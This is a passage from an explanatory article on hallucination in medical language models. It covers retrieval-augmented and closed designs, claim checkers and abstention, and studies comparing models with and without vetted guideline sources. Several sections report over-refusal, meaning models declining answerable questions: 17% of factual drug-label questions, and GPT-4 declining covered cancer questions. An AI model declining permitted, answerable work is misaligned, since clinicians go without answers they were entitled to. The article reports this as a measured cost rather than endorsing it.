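Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that erred only on questions longer than a million words would err on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small if the algorithms are suitable and the training data is good and plentiful enough. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that this works when the questions are consistent with the training data, which an open world does not guarantee. It also observes that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

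### The case for closing the system, and the price

The OpenAI paper gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could look up answers in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it would never hallucinate.

This is consistent with both kinds of theorem. The program is not designed to reproduce the variety of ordinary text, so it is badly calibrated and the statistical lower bound does not apply to it. Xu and his coauthors, who make the diagonal argument, accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also state that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database, though they consider how well this works at scale an open question. They conclude that nobody should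 let a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as a knowledge base, programmed limits or human control.

The theoretical case for closed systems rests on this example. The designer gives up answering every question so that the system can look up arbitrary facts instead of guessing them. The guarantee holds only if every stored answer is correct and the program matches each question to the right entry, reproduces that entry unchanged, and abstains when nothing matches. A patient chatbot limited to approved replies comes close to meeting these conditions, but it can still match a question to the wrong reply.

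A system that abstains to avoid false answers has a lower response rate. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that the real question is how many inputs a system can cover without ever giving a false answer. For some classes of yes-or-no questions, no program can answer every question correctly. A finite list of approved answers avoids that obstacle only by leaving out everything else.

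In an invented example, clinicians ask a closed system and an open one the same 1,000 questions. The approved sources contain the answers to 600, and both systems get those right. The closed system declines the other 400, so its response rate is 60%. The open system answers them from memory, getting 320 right and 80 wrong. Closing the system prevents 80 errors but loses 320 correct answers.

Under the scoring rule, whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on *t*. At *t* = 0.5, where an error loses 1 point, the open system's extra answers add 320 − 80 = 240 points, so declining them was a mistake. At *t* = 0.9, where an error loses 9 points, they change the score by 320 − 720 = −400 points, so declining was right. The two choices score equally at *t* = 0.8, which is the open system's accuracy on those 400 questions. A model that answered only those of the 400 it would get right would outscore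 both systems, but the SimpleQA results give little reason to trust models to identify them.

A model can mislead by overstating its uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user asking about recent diplomatic negotiations. A model that invents a 15% tariff cut is hallucinating. But if it knows some facts about the talks and replies that it is uncertain about every aspect of them, its reply is also untrue. A clinical system that finds a drug in the chart but no dose should report the drug and say that the dose is missing.

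### Why retrieval alone is not enough

Retrieval-augmented generation doesn't by itself meet the conditions of the database example. Users can ask anything, so there is no fixed list of questions. The search may return passages that don't contain the answer. The model also writes its own sentences, so it can add a detail from its training or combine two passages wrongly. The argument about grading still applies, because if training has rewarded guesses over "I don't know", the model has the same incentive to guess when the search fails. Search also may not help with mistakes about text the model already has, such as miscounting letters. In a hospital, the equivalent might be adding up a day's doses incorrectly from a complete chart.

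Retrieval makes the problem easier. When the search finds the right passage, the model no longer has to recall an arbitrary fact, and a checker can compare the answer with the source. The result then depends on the checker, which can be wrong too if it is a language model. Deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful to a guideline takes judgment, unlike looking up a diagnosis code on a list. Xu and colleagues derive from their theorem that no language model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking itself, although such checks may still reduce them.

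### From proofs to rates

Predicting a clinical chatbot's error rate from the birthday theorem would require knowing what share of the relevant facts appear only once in its training data, how often users ask about them, and how far later training has moved the model from calibration. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely confirm the relationship between these quantities. But the theorem gives a minimum error rate only for calibrated models. A finished product can have a lower rate if it abstains, or a higher one if, for example, it poorly stores facts that appear often.

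The inevitability theorem is even less informative about error rates, because it applies equally to a model that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a billion. As Xu and his coauthors acknowledge, it also doesn't cover errors on problems that a model has the computing power to solve. Most of the fabrications that worried doctors, such as invented references and allergies, are errors of this kind.

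The database example proves that a closed system can have a fabrication rate of zero under strict conditions, but we can't use it to estimate the rate for a system that meets only some of them. Two retrieval systems could use the same model and the same guidelines, and one could fabricate ten times as often as the other because its search misses more passages or it abstains less readily.

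## How closed designs work, step by step

A closed system passes a question through several steps, and any of them can fail. For example, a doctor might ask whether a 73-year-old man with chronic low back pain needs a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, because of his kidneys. His creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 52 milliliters per minute, roughly half the value in a healthy young adult. The case is adapted from *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models apply drug-safety rules to the right patients. The rule here is that doctors reduce the dose in older adults whose clearance is below 30, so this man's kidneys don't require a reduction. To answer correctly, a system has to find the rule and compare its threshold with 52.

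### Preparing the corpus

The designer first chooses the documents. The corpus in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, with guidelines dating from 2012 to 2024. A collection spanning those years may contain advice that newer guidelines have replaced, and a system that repeats the old advice accurately will still be wrong.

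Software then cuts the documents into passages, called chunks. The cardiology chunks had at most 500 tokens, and neighboring chunks overlapped by 20%, so a sentence cut off at the end of one was likely to appear whole in the next. If a cut separates the heading "Creatinine clearance below 30" from the line "reduce the dose", the second chunk reads like advice for every patient.

Tables are a particular problem because drug references often put kidney doses in them. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, built a test from 700 US drug labels and discarded tables that their software could not reliably convert to plain text. This does little harm in a test whose questions come from the remaining text, but a hospital that discarded such tables might lose the dose it needed. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology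 Guidelines*, avoided this by entering the tables and figures from four European heart guidelines by hand and checking each against the original. One version of their index stored each recommendation in a table as a separate chunk, along with its grade.

### Finding the passage

Keyword search looks for passages that contain the words in the question. The standard method, BM25, gives a passage a higher score if it contains more of those words, counts rare words such as "tramadol" more than common ones, and adjusts for the passage's length. It can miss a passage that uses "renal impairment" where the doctor wrote "kidneys".

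Embedding search can match the two phrasings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and its training gives texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *d* is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths, so that only direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on tramadol in kidney disease is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on tramadol overdose at (1, 0) scores 0.6. A high score means that the passage is about a similar subject, but it may not answer the question. A passage on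 tramadol in liver disease might score almost as well as the one on kidney disease.

In the test by Xiong and colleagues, keyword search worked better than embedding search on drug labels. Counting only the top result, the keyword method BM25 found 56% of the passages needed for simple factual questions, while the better of two embedding models found 42%. Combining keyword and embedding scores with equal weight found 58%.

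In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) combined the two searches by rank. Their system gave each passage a score of 1/(60 + its rank) for each search and added the two scores. A passage ranked first in one search and fourth in the other would score 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320, just below the 2/62 = 0.0323 for a passage ranked second in both. A slower model then compared the top 20 passages directly with the question and kept the best five. For questions written from a single German guideline on mouth cancer, those five included the right passage 92% of the time. For factual questions on the more varied drug labels, the best search Xiong's team tried returned 76% of the needed passages in its top five.

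### The original RAG formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. They divided Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and combined an embedding search with a language model in one formula:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *pη*(*z* | *x*) × Π *pθ*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

- ***x*** is the question, ***y*** is a possible answer, and ***yᵢ*** is the answer's *i*th token.
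- ***z*** is a retrieved passage. The sum Σ runs over the top few passages, five or ten in training.
- ***pη*(*z* | *x*)** is the weight that the search gives to a passage. It is proportional to e raised to the power *q* · *d*, the product of the two embeddings.
- ***pθ*** is the language model's probability for the next token, given the question, one passage and the answer so far. The product Π multiplies these probabilities over all the tokens.

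The model works out how likely an answer would be from each passage alone, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages that fit the question better. Suppose the search returns the kidney passage with a score of 5 and the overdose passage with a score of 4. Their weights are e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73 and 0.27. If the model would answer "No" with probability 0.9 from the kidney passage and 0.3 from the overdose passage, the overall probability of "No" is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.74.

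The formula also made training easier because Lewis and his coauthors needed only questions and their answers, without labels showing the right passage for each. Raising the probability of correct answers also trained the search to favor the passages that made those answers likely.

A second version, RAG-Token, averages over the passages at every token instead of once per answer, which helps when an answer needs facts from several passages. But it could also make the model more likely to pair one drug with another drug's dose, which could be dangerous. Suppose two equally weighted passages cover different painkillers. The first passage gives the first drug's name a probability of 0.9 and the second drug's dose 0.1, and the second passage does the reverse. The original version gives this false pairing a probability of 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. RAG-Token averages the name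 and the dose separately, to 0.5 each, so it gives the pairing 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Neither version is a closed system, because the model can still answer from memory. On one set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only quote, which would have scored zero on those queries. A hospital might see it as a flaw, because no retrieved passage supports an answer given from memory.

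### Writing and citing the answer

Current systems usually drop the averaging and put the best passages into the prompt together, as Vollmer and colleagues did with five passages. A closed design also instructs the model to answer only from those passages, cite one for each statement, and say so if they don't contain the answer. Many systems with retrieval don't restrict the model to the passages. The standard prompt in Vollmer's study told models to refer to current guidelines and evidence and to be open about uncertainty, but it did not tell them to set aside what they had learned in training.

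Even a model that has this instruction may not follow it. In one response printed in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, a model first concluded correctly that the man with back pain didn't need a lower dose of any of the listed painkillers. It then changed its answer on the grounds that tramadol can build up in moderate kidney impairment. This general concern is common in medical writing, but the rule applies only below 30. In a closed system, a model could make the same mistake while linking to the correct rule, which would be misgrounding.

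To make citations possible, the software gives each passage an identifier, and the model writes that identifier after the statement the passage supports. Ordinary code can confirm that the identifier exists, which rules out links to invented papers, but not that the passage supports the statement. When Xiong's team gave models a complete drug label and asked for citations, the best model scored 0.53 out of 1 on factual questions, using a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary citations. Labels often repeat the same fact in several sections, so some of the citations marked wrong may have been adequate.

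### Checking each statement

A further step can compare the finished answer with the sources. Masimov's team's system first splits an answer into individual claims, such as "the patient's clearance is 52" and "the threshold for reducing the dose is 30". It sets aside claims about the patient, which no guideline can confirm. For each remaining claim, it retrieves five chunks, and a second language model labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. The first model then rewrites refuted claims, and the check repeats up to three times.

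To test the checker, the team had the first model answer 160 cardiology questions without any guideline text, so that errors would occur naturally. They then audited all 606 of the checker's refutations. Only 284 (47%) caught real hallucinations. In 235 (39%), the checker was wrong because the claim agreed with the guideline. In the rest, the claim followed some other source or another version of the guideline. False alarms sometimes led the first model to rewrite a correct claim into an incorrect one. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker was still flagging in final answers.

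Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 1.7% of final answers, but that figure covers only errors the checker still flagged. When a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, 5 were wrong. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the team estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a wide margin (0.7% to 6.7%) because the sample was small. That is about 450 wrong claims across 1,920 answers, or roughly one for every four answers. All five errors the doctor found were near misses rather than outright fabrications. One, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

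Other checkers have similar limits. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rate how far an article supports a claim, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. It matched human-assigned labels about 73% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5 did. Some disagreements came from partly supported claims. One claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the cited article covered only two. The model rated this as partial agreement, while the test's label was neutral. Splitting the claim into four, one for each treatment, would have given each part a clear answer.

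*VeriFact* (2025) describes a checker that compares draft text with a patient's record and labels some statements as not addressed in the record. That label is ambiguous, because the statement may be a hallucination or something the patient told the doctor that morning.

### Declining to answer

A system should abstain when its sources don't contain the answer, and also when the question leaves out a fact needed to apply the rule. If the doctor had mentioned kidney disease but not clearance, the system could not have determined the answer even if the search had returned the right passage. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) includes a similar question from someone who wants another 500 milligrams of paracetamol because the first dose did not work well enough. The benchmark labels the question ambiguous because it doesn't give the time since the first dose, which a useful system would ask for.

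*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose passages contained enough information for a definite answer from those whose passages did not. Giving models passages made them decline fewer questions. The share declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of that drop is desirable, since passages often supply the answer. But the models also gave false answers when the passages were related to the question but insufficient to answer it.

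More recent models, tested on drug labels, err more often by declining questions they should answer. Xiong's team asked ten models questions about terms that appeared nowhere in the label. On average the models declined 97% of these, but they also declined 17% of the factual questions that the label answered, and 28% of those that required two sections of the label. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined the fewest factual questions, 11%, but answered 23% of the unanswerable ones, the most of any model. A missing term is fairly easy to notice, so models may do worse on real questions that a label answers only in part.

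### Stricter designs

Some designs reduce how much the model writes. In the strictest, the software allows only entries from a fixed list, such as diagnosis codes. Before the model picks each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that could not continue a valid entry. That rules out invented codes but not wrong ones, such as the code for stage 4 kidney disease on the record of a patient with stage 3. If the list has no "none of these" option, the restriction can create an error, because the model has to choose an entry even when none fits.

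A system can answer in full sentences by quoting them verbatim instead of writing them. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this on British hospital and national guidelines. The model selects one guideline, then receives its text with every line numbered. It returns only line numbers, and ordinary software prints those lines, so no invented dose can appear. This worked better than asking the model to copy out the relevant sentences, which allows it to change words.

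The model can still leave out something important. It may select "reduce the dose" but omit the line that limits this to patients below 30. The advice would then be wrong for the man with back pain, even though every word came from the guideline. The best versions recovered up to 95–97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, and prompts meant to keep only essential and safety-critical sentences left out more. The system also uses only one guideline per question. Ive and colleagues argue that hospital guidelines usually have dedicated sections for groups such as kidney patients, but a question that spans two guidelines would get only half its answer.

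Selecting the right words to quote is hard even for people. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a quotation system for research papers on language technology and marked by hand which words in 100 retrieved passages answered the query. For one query, the annotators kept 2% of one passage and 76% of another. The best model scored 54 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators' choices. It lost points because many quotations were too long, too short or irrelevant, though all of them were exact.

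Having clinicians approve replies in advance prevents hallucinated wording and, if the clinicians are careful, dangerous omissions within a reply. The system can still choose the wrong reply for a patient or send one that is out of date. For example, an approved reply written for severe kidney disease would mislead a patient with moderate disease.

Filters work on text the model has already written. A program can delete every statement that a checker fails to support, or hold back a whole answer when confidence is low. Joren's team trained a simple formula to predict hallucinations from the model's own confidence and a separate judgment of whether the passages were sufficient. Among the questions still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. The designer can set a strict cutoff for medicine and a looser one for casual use. Filters miss errors that look well supported, and they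 also cause omissions. A filter that deleted everything Masimov's checker refuted would have removed 284 confirmed hallucinations and 322 claims that were not confirmed as hallucinations. Deleting a qualification such as "only below 30" can also make a true answer false.

Finally, a clinician can approve the output before anyone acts on it. This can stop any kind of error if the clinician notices it. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) describe an error that a hurried reader could miss. They asked Claude for an antibiotic dose for a 10-kilogram toddler on continuous dialysis. Its early calculations, based on a published model of the drug, were correct. It then recommended 320–400 milligrams a day, less than half the dose in the literature, and described this as 13–17 milligrams per kilogram per hour, when the correct conversion is 1.3–1.7. A calculator built into the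 software would have fixed the conversion but not the dose.

Reviewers can also focus on the riskiest statements. Among claims that Masimov's checker had accepted, the doctor found 3 of 11 wrong when a second, stronger model disputed them, compared with 2 of 89 when it did not.

### A simple model of the errors

A short formula shows how these steps combine:

hallucination rate = *h* × *u* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *f*

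Here *h* is the chance that the system finds the right passage, and *u* is the chance that it then misuses it. *a* is the chance that the system answers anyway when it doesn't find the passage, and *f* is the chance that such an answer is false. The result is a rate per question asked. The table uses illustrative values of *u* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.4.

| *h* | *a* | Response rate | Hallucinations per question asked | Hallucinations per answer given |
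|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 96% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.92 | 0 | 92% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 75% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In the first row, misused passages contribute 0.92 × 0.02 = 1.84% and answers without a passage contribute 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6%. The system fails to find a passage for 8% of questions, yet those questions produce almost half of the hallucinations. If it always abstains on them, only the 1.84% from misused passages remains.

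Poor coverage does the most harm when the system keeps answering. With *a* = 0.5, lowering *h* from 0.92 to 0.50 more than triples the rate. With *a* = 0, the rate per question falls from 1.8% to 1.0% because the system attempts fewer questions. The answers it gives are no more reliable than before, and half of the doctors get no answer. Abstention prevents gaps in the corpus from causing false answers, but making the system more useful requires a better corpus or a better search.

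The value of *h* depends on both whether the corpus contains the answer and whether the search finds it. The 92% in Vollmer's study measures only the search, because every question came from the guideline. If doctors used the same system on a ward where the guideline covered 60% of their questions, *h* would be 0.6 × 0.92 ≈ 0.55 and, with *a* = 0.5, the hallucination rate would be about 10%.

The formula doesn't count the correct answers lost by abstaining. In the first row, the system answers 40 of every 1,000 questions without having the right passage, and gets 24 right and 16 wrong. For drug doses, preventing the 16 errors is almost certainly worth losing the 24 correct answers. The formula also assumes that the system always answers when it has the right passage. If it wrongly declined 17% of them, which was the average for factual questions in Xiong's test, another 16% of all questions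 would go unanswered.

The least certain value is *u*. When Xiong's team gave models exactly the passages they needed, the models answered 78–82% of factual questions correctly. The failure rate of about 20% overstates *u*, because some of the failures were probably refusals and the automatic grader was strict. In a check of 19 answers, it accepted only two-thirds of those that human annotators considered correct. But *u* could easily be more than 0.02. At 0.10, the rate in the first row would rise from 3.4% to 10.8%, with most of it coming from misused passages, so better search would do little to help.

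Few studies measure these quantities separately. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of health care retrieval systems in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). Only 47 evaluated the search on its own, and only 22 checked in fine detail whether the evidence supported what the system wrote. In the others, a low hallucination rate could result from a good search, careful use of the passages or refusals to answer difficult questions.

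## Controlled comparisons: the same model with and without a closed source

The most direct way to measure the effect of a closed source is to ask one model the same questions with and without it. If nothing else changes, any difference too large to be chance comes from the source. A comparison between two products can't isolate the source's effect, because products usually also differ in their models, instructions and search methods.

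### One set of cancer questions, three sources

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, made this comparison with cancer questions in Japanese. They built six chatbots, three on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot used the cancer information website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review, one used the top ten Google results, and one had no source.

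Each chatbot received the same 62 questions. Of these, 31 were on topics the website covered. The other 31 were on topics it did not cover, taken from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site. The instruction included "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know".

The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, false statements or claims without evidence that could cause medical harm. One question was which hospital in a district of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. The chatbots without a source listed three hospitals, one under a name the reviewers marked as nonexistent. The GPT-4 chatbot with the vetted website replied that its text had no information about hospitals there. The GPT-3.5 version gave the same answer and suggested contacting a cancer consultation center.

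The paper's abstract gives hallucination rates of 0% (GPT-4) and 6% (GPT-3.5) with the vetted website, 6% and 10% with Google, and about 40% with no source. The website and Google rates are based on the 31 questions that the website covered, while the 40% is based on all 62. The table uses all 62 questions for every chatbot.

| Source and model | Answered | With a hallucination | Rate per question asked | Rate per answer given | Without a hallucination |
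|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 22 |
| Vetted website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% | 28 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% | 22 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% | 36 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% | 39 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% | 37 |

The Google chatbots look much worse on this basis, with a hallucination in more than a quarter of their answers. The paper also reports rates of 2%, 18% and 39% for the three sources with the models combined. These too are percentages of all questions asked, although the paper describes them as covering only the questions that received answers. As percentages of answers given, they would be 4%, 28% and 39%.

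Across the six chatbots, the sound answers in the last column include 35 that the team called unclear, such as a reply that Sapporo has hospitals that treat bile duct cancer.

### What the refusals cost

With the closed source, GPT-4 gave 22 sound answers instead of 39, and GPT-3.5 gave 28 instead of 37. The whole drop came from questions that the website did not cover. The next table separates these from the questions it did cover. Each cell gives the number of sound answers, hallucinations and refusals, in that order.

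| Source and model | 31 covered questions | 31 questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted website, GPT-4 | 22 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 / 31 |
| Vetted website, GPT-3.5 | 28 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 31 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 12 / 2 / 17 | 10 / 6 / 15 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 25 / 3 / 3 | 11 / 11 / 9 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 19 / 12 / 0 | 20 / 11 / 0 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 16 / 15 / 0 | 21 / 10 / 0 |

On questions the vetted website covered, restricting the chatbots to it removed nearly all the hallucinations and raised the number of sound answers from 19 to 22 for GPT-4 and from 16 to 28 for GPT-3.5. On the other questions, both closed chatbots declined to answer every time, which prevented 21 hallucinations but also lost 41 sound answers.

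The overall loss therefore depends on the share of users' questions that the source covers, which the researchers set at half. Going by these small counts, the closed GPT-4 chatbot would give more sound answers than the open one if the website covered more than about 87% of questions. For GPT-3.5, the figure is about 64%.

Whether closing the system is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a hallucination does. Under the scoring rule that rewards abstention, with a penalty of *c* points for each hallucination, GPT-4 scores 22 with the vetted website and 39 − 23*c* without it, so the closed version is ahead when *c* is above 17/23, or about 0.74. Closing the system was therefore worthwhile if a hallucination did at least as much harm as a sound answer did good, even though half the test questions lay outside its source. GPT-3.5 with the website scores 28 − 2*c*, which beats the closed GPT-4's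 22 when *c* is below 3. This made GPT-3.5 the better choice for casual questions, but the more cautious GPT-4 would be better for drug doses, where a hallucination can do more harm.

With the same search, GPT-4 declined 9 questions that the website covered and GPT-3.5 declined 1. GPT-4 may have declined even when the search returned the right passage, or GPT-3.5 may have answered from memory when the search failed. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations.

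The counts also rest largely on one person's judgment. The abstract describes two clinicians reviewing the answers independently, but according to the methods section, one author classified them all and consulted a physician about ambiguous ones. The paper does not mention hiding which chatbot wrote each answer. The text refers to 76 hallucinations, but the tables contain 72. These problems could shift a few answers between categories but are unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 12 on the covered questions.

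### The open web or vetted sites

With Google as its source, GPT-4 declined 32 of the 62 questions, but the answers it gave were not reliably better. On topics that the cancer website did not cover, 6 of its 16 answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as with no source. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both chatbots that used Google recommended one without good evidence. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages behind such answers, so some may accurately repeat a website's errors. Such an answer would count as a hallucination by the open-domain standard but as correct by the closed-domain one.

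Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, isolated the effect of restricting search to vetted sites. Three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant that answers from web pages, each answered 130 neurology questions four times with the whole web available and four times with search restricted to the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setup had produced it.

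| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, vetted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (basic) | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

For the basic version, the share of answers rated wrong also fell by about a third, from 12%. For the two stronger versions it hardly changed, and the gain came from answers that would otherwise have been inaccurate. This difference matters for safety because potentially harmful advice counted as "wrong". The basic version was also the most sensitive to poor sources. Citing at least one nonprofessional page, such as a blog or a news site, halved its odds of a better rating but made no significant difference for the strongest version.

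The study measured correctness rather than hallucination, and it did not include a test without search. Masanneck's team had also written the questions from the Academy's guidelines, so the restriction directed the search to the source of the answers. They suggest repeating the test with European guidelines as the permitted source, which would show how much of the gain comes from matching the source to the questions.

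### Weaker and stronger models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, and a newer model might answer accurately without a source. Vollmer and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the German mouth cancer guideline. They asked five models 50 questions, both with and without passages from the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared every answer with the guideline's answer and flagged any that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or that invented specifics.

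| Model | Answers flagged without the guideline | Answers flagged with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |
| All five | 42% | 4% |

Without the guideline, the worst model's rate was more than twice the best one's. With it, all five had rates between 2% and 6%, so on these questions having the source mattered more than the choice of model. The rate also fell on new questions, from 32% to 1% on 25 more from the same guideline and from 40% to 4% on 20 from a guideline about jaw damage caused by certain bone drugs.

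The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Vollmer's team had planned to rely on three surgeons who would not know which answers used the guideline. Software deleted the citations from every answer, but the surgeons' guesses about which ones used the guideline were still right 98.5% of the time. Their expectations could have influenced their ratings, so the team gave more weight to the judge. Nobody told the judge which answers used the guideline, but it may also have recognized them by their style. Its scores agreed closely with the surgeons', which is only partly reassuring because it may share their bias.

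An earlier round of the same study shows how much the measured hallucination rate depends on the grader. In late 2025 the surgeons flagged hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a chatbot equipped with the guideline and in 1.3% to 10.0% of answers from four models without it, which gave no sign of a tenfold benefit. The 1.3% was for Mistral, but the judge later flagged 36% of its answers to the same questions, also without the guideline. The surgeons had evidently become much stricter by the second round, when their overall rate was close to the judge's (16.5% against 18.2%).

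The task also favored the versions with the guideline. A third of the questions asked for details such as the strength of a recommendation, and every model was instructed to give these grades where possible. A model without the text could only recall or guess them. Retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, which gave fewer opportunities for mistakes, but the reduction in hallucination remained large after the team adjusted for length.

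Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, obtained a different result for strong models. They tested Llama 3.2 11B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. It answered 100 synthetic requests for advice about iodinated contrast, the injected dye that makes organs and blood vessels easier to see on CT scans. In the closed version, software retrieved four passages from a small collection of guideline-based questions and answers.

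A radiologist who did not know which model had written each reply found hallucinations in 8 of the 100 replies without retrieval and in none of the replies with it. In one case, the model without retrieval gave a total dose of 5–10 milliliters for a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms. With retrieval, it calculated 22.5–30 milliliters from the child's weight. The radiologist also counted missing contraindications, which are omissions rather than hallucinations in the sense used here.

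Three larger commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no hallucinations in the same 100 cases without a source. The radiologist also ranked all three, on average, above the small model with retrieval. A closed source made a weak model as free of serious errors as the stronger ones, but the test was too easy to show whether the stronger models would also benefit from a source.

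The difference between 0% for these three models and 28% for GPT-5, a more recent model, probably comes from the different questions and graders. Rules for contrast dye appear in many training documents, but the exact grades in one German guideline appear in few. According to the theory of facts that appear only once, a model without a source should guess most on questions like those about the German grades. If so, a closed source would help strong models mainly with local protocols, recent changes and exact wording.

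### Using the source only to check

In the studies discussed so far, the model received the source before it wrote. In the cardiology test by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and the guidelines served only to check and correct its claims. The team ran all 160 questions three times with each of four versions of the search, for a total of 1,920 final answers.

This comparison is between each answer before and after checking. Masimov's team describe a roughly tenfold reduction, from 284 confirmed false claims to 32 answers still flagged with a genuine error, but that compares claims with answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 errors, so the reduction in claims is closer to sixfold.

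Both figures exclude the false claims that the checker accepted, which the team estimated at about 452. Including them gives about 736 false claims before correction and, if the accepted ones stayed in the answers, about 500 afterwards, a fall of roughly a third. The estimate of 452 has a wide margin (95 to 963), so the true fall could be from about a fifth to three-fifths.

This effect is much weaker than the fall from 42% to 4% in the mouth cancer study. The difference suggests that a source helps more when provided before the model writes than after, but no one has tested this directly with the same questions, models and graders.

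The errors were mostly small deviations. Of the 59 distinct false claims that the doctor confirmed, 25 had a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 misstated a recommendation's strength or logic. Only 6 attributed content to a part of a guideline that did not contain it. Running the checker repeatedly helped more than narrowing its search. A single run caught 36–41% of the 59, while three runs together caught 42 (71%), or 47 (80%) when the search was restricted to the right guideline and section.

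### Invented medical codes

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and give each its code from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of medical concepts. A code counted as a hallucination if it did not exist in the US edition of March 2025. This let them count fabrications exactly, whereas deciding whether an answer about cancer contains a hallucination is partly a matter of judgment.

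Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist, depending on the model and the form of the task. The paper also reports a range of about 20% to 55%, which counts each distinct code once. This range is higher because the models invented many different codes and used each only a few times.

With retrieval, the model first listed the terms. Software then found the five official concept names closest to each term, and the model had to choose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each, which was possible because the software did not block codes outside the list.

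Coding quality fell at the same time. The table compares retrieval with the most similar task without retrieval, in which the model listed the terms and supplied the codes from memory. Precision is the share of the model's codes that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct codes that the model found.

| Model | Invented codes | Precision | Recall |
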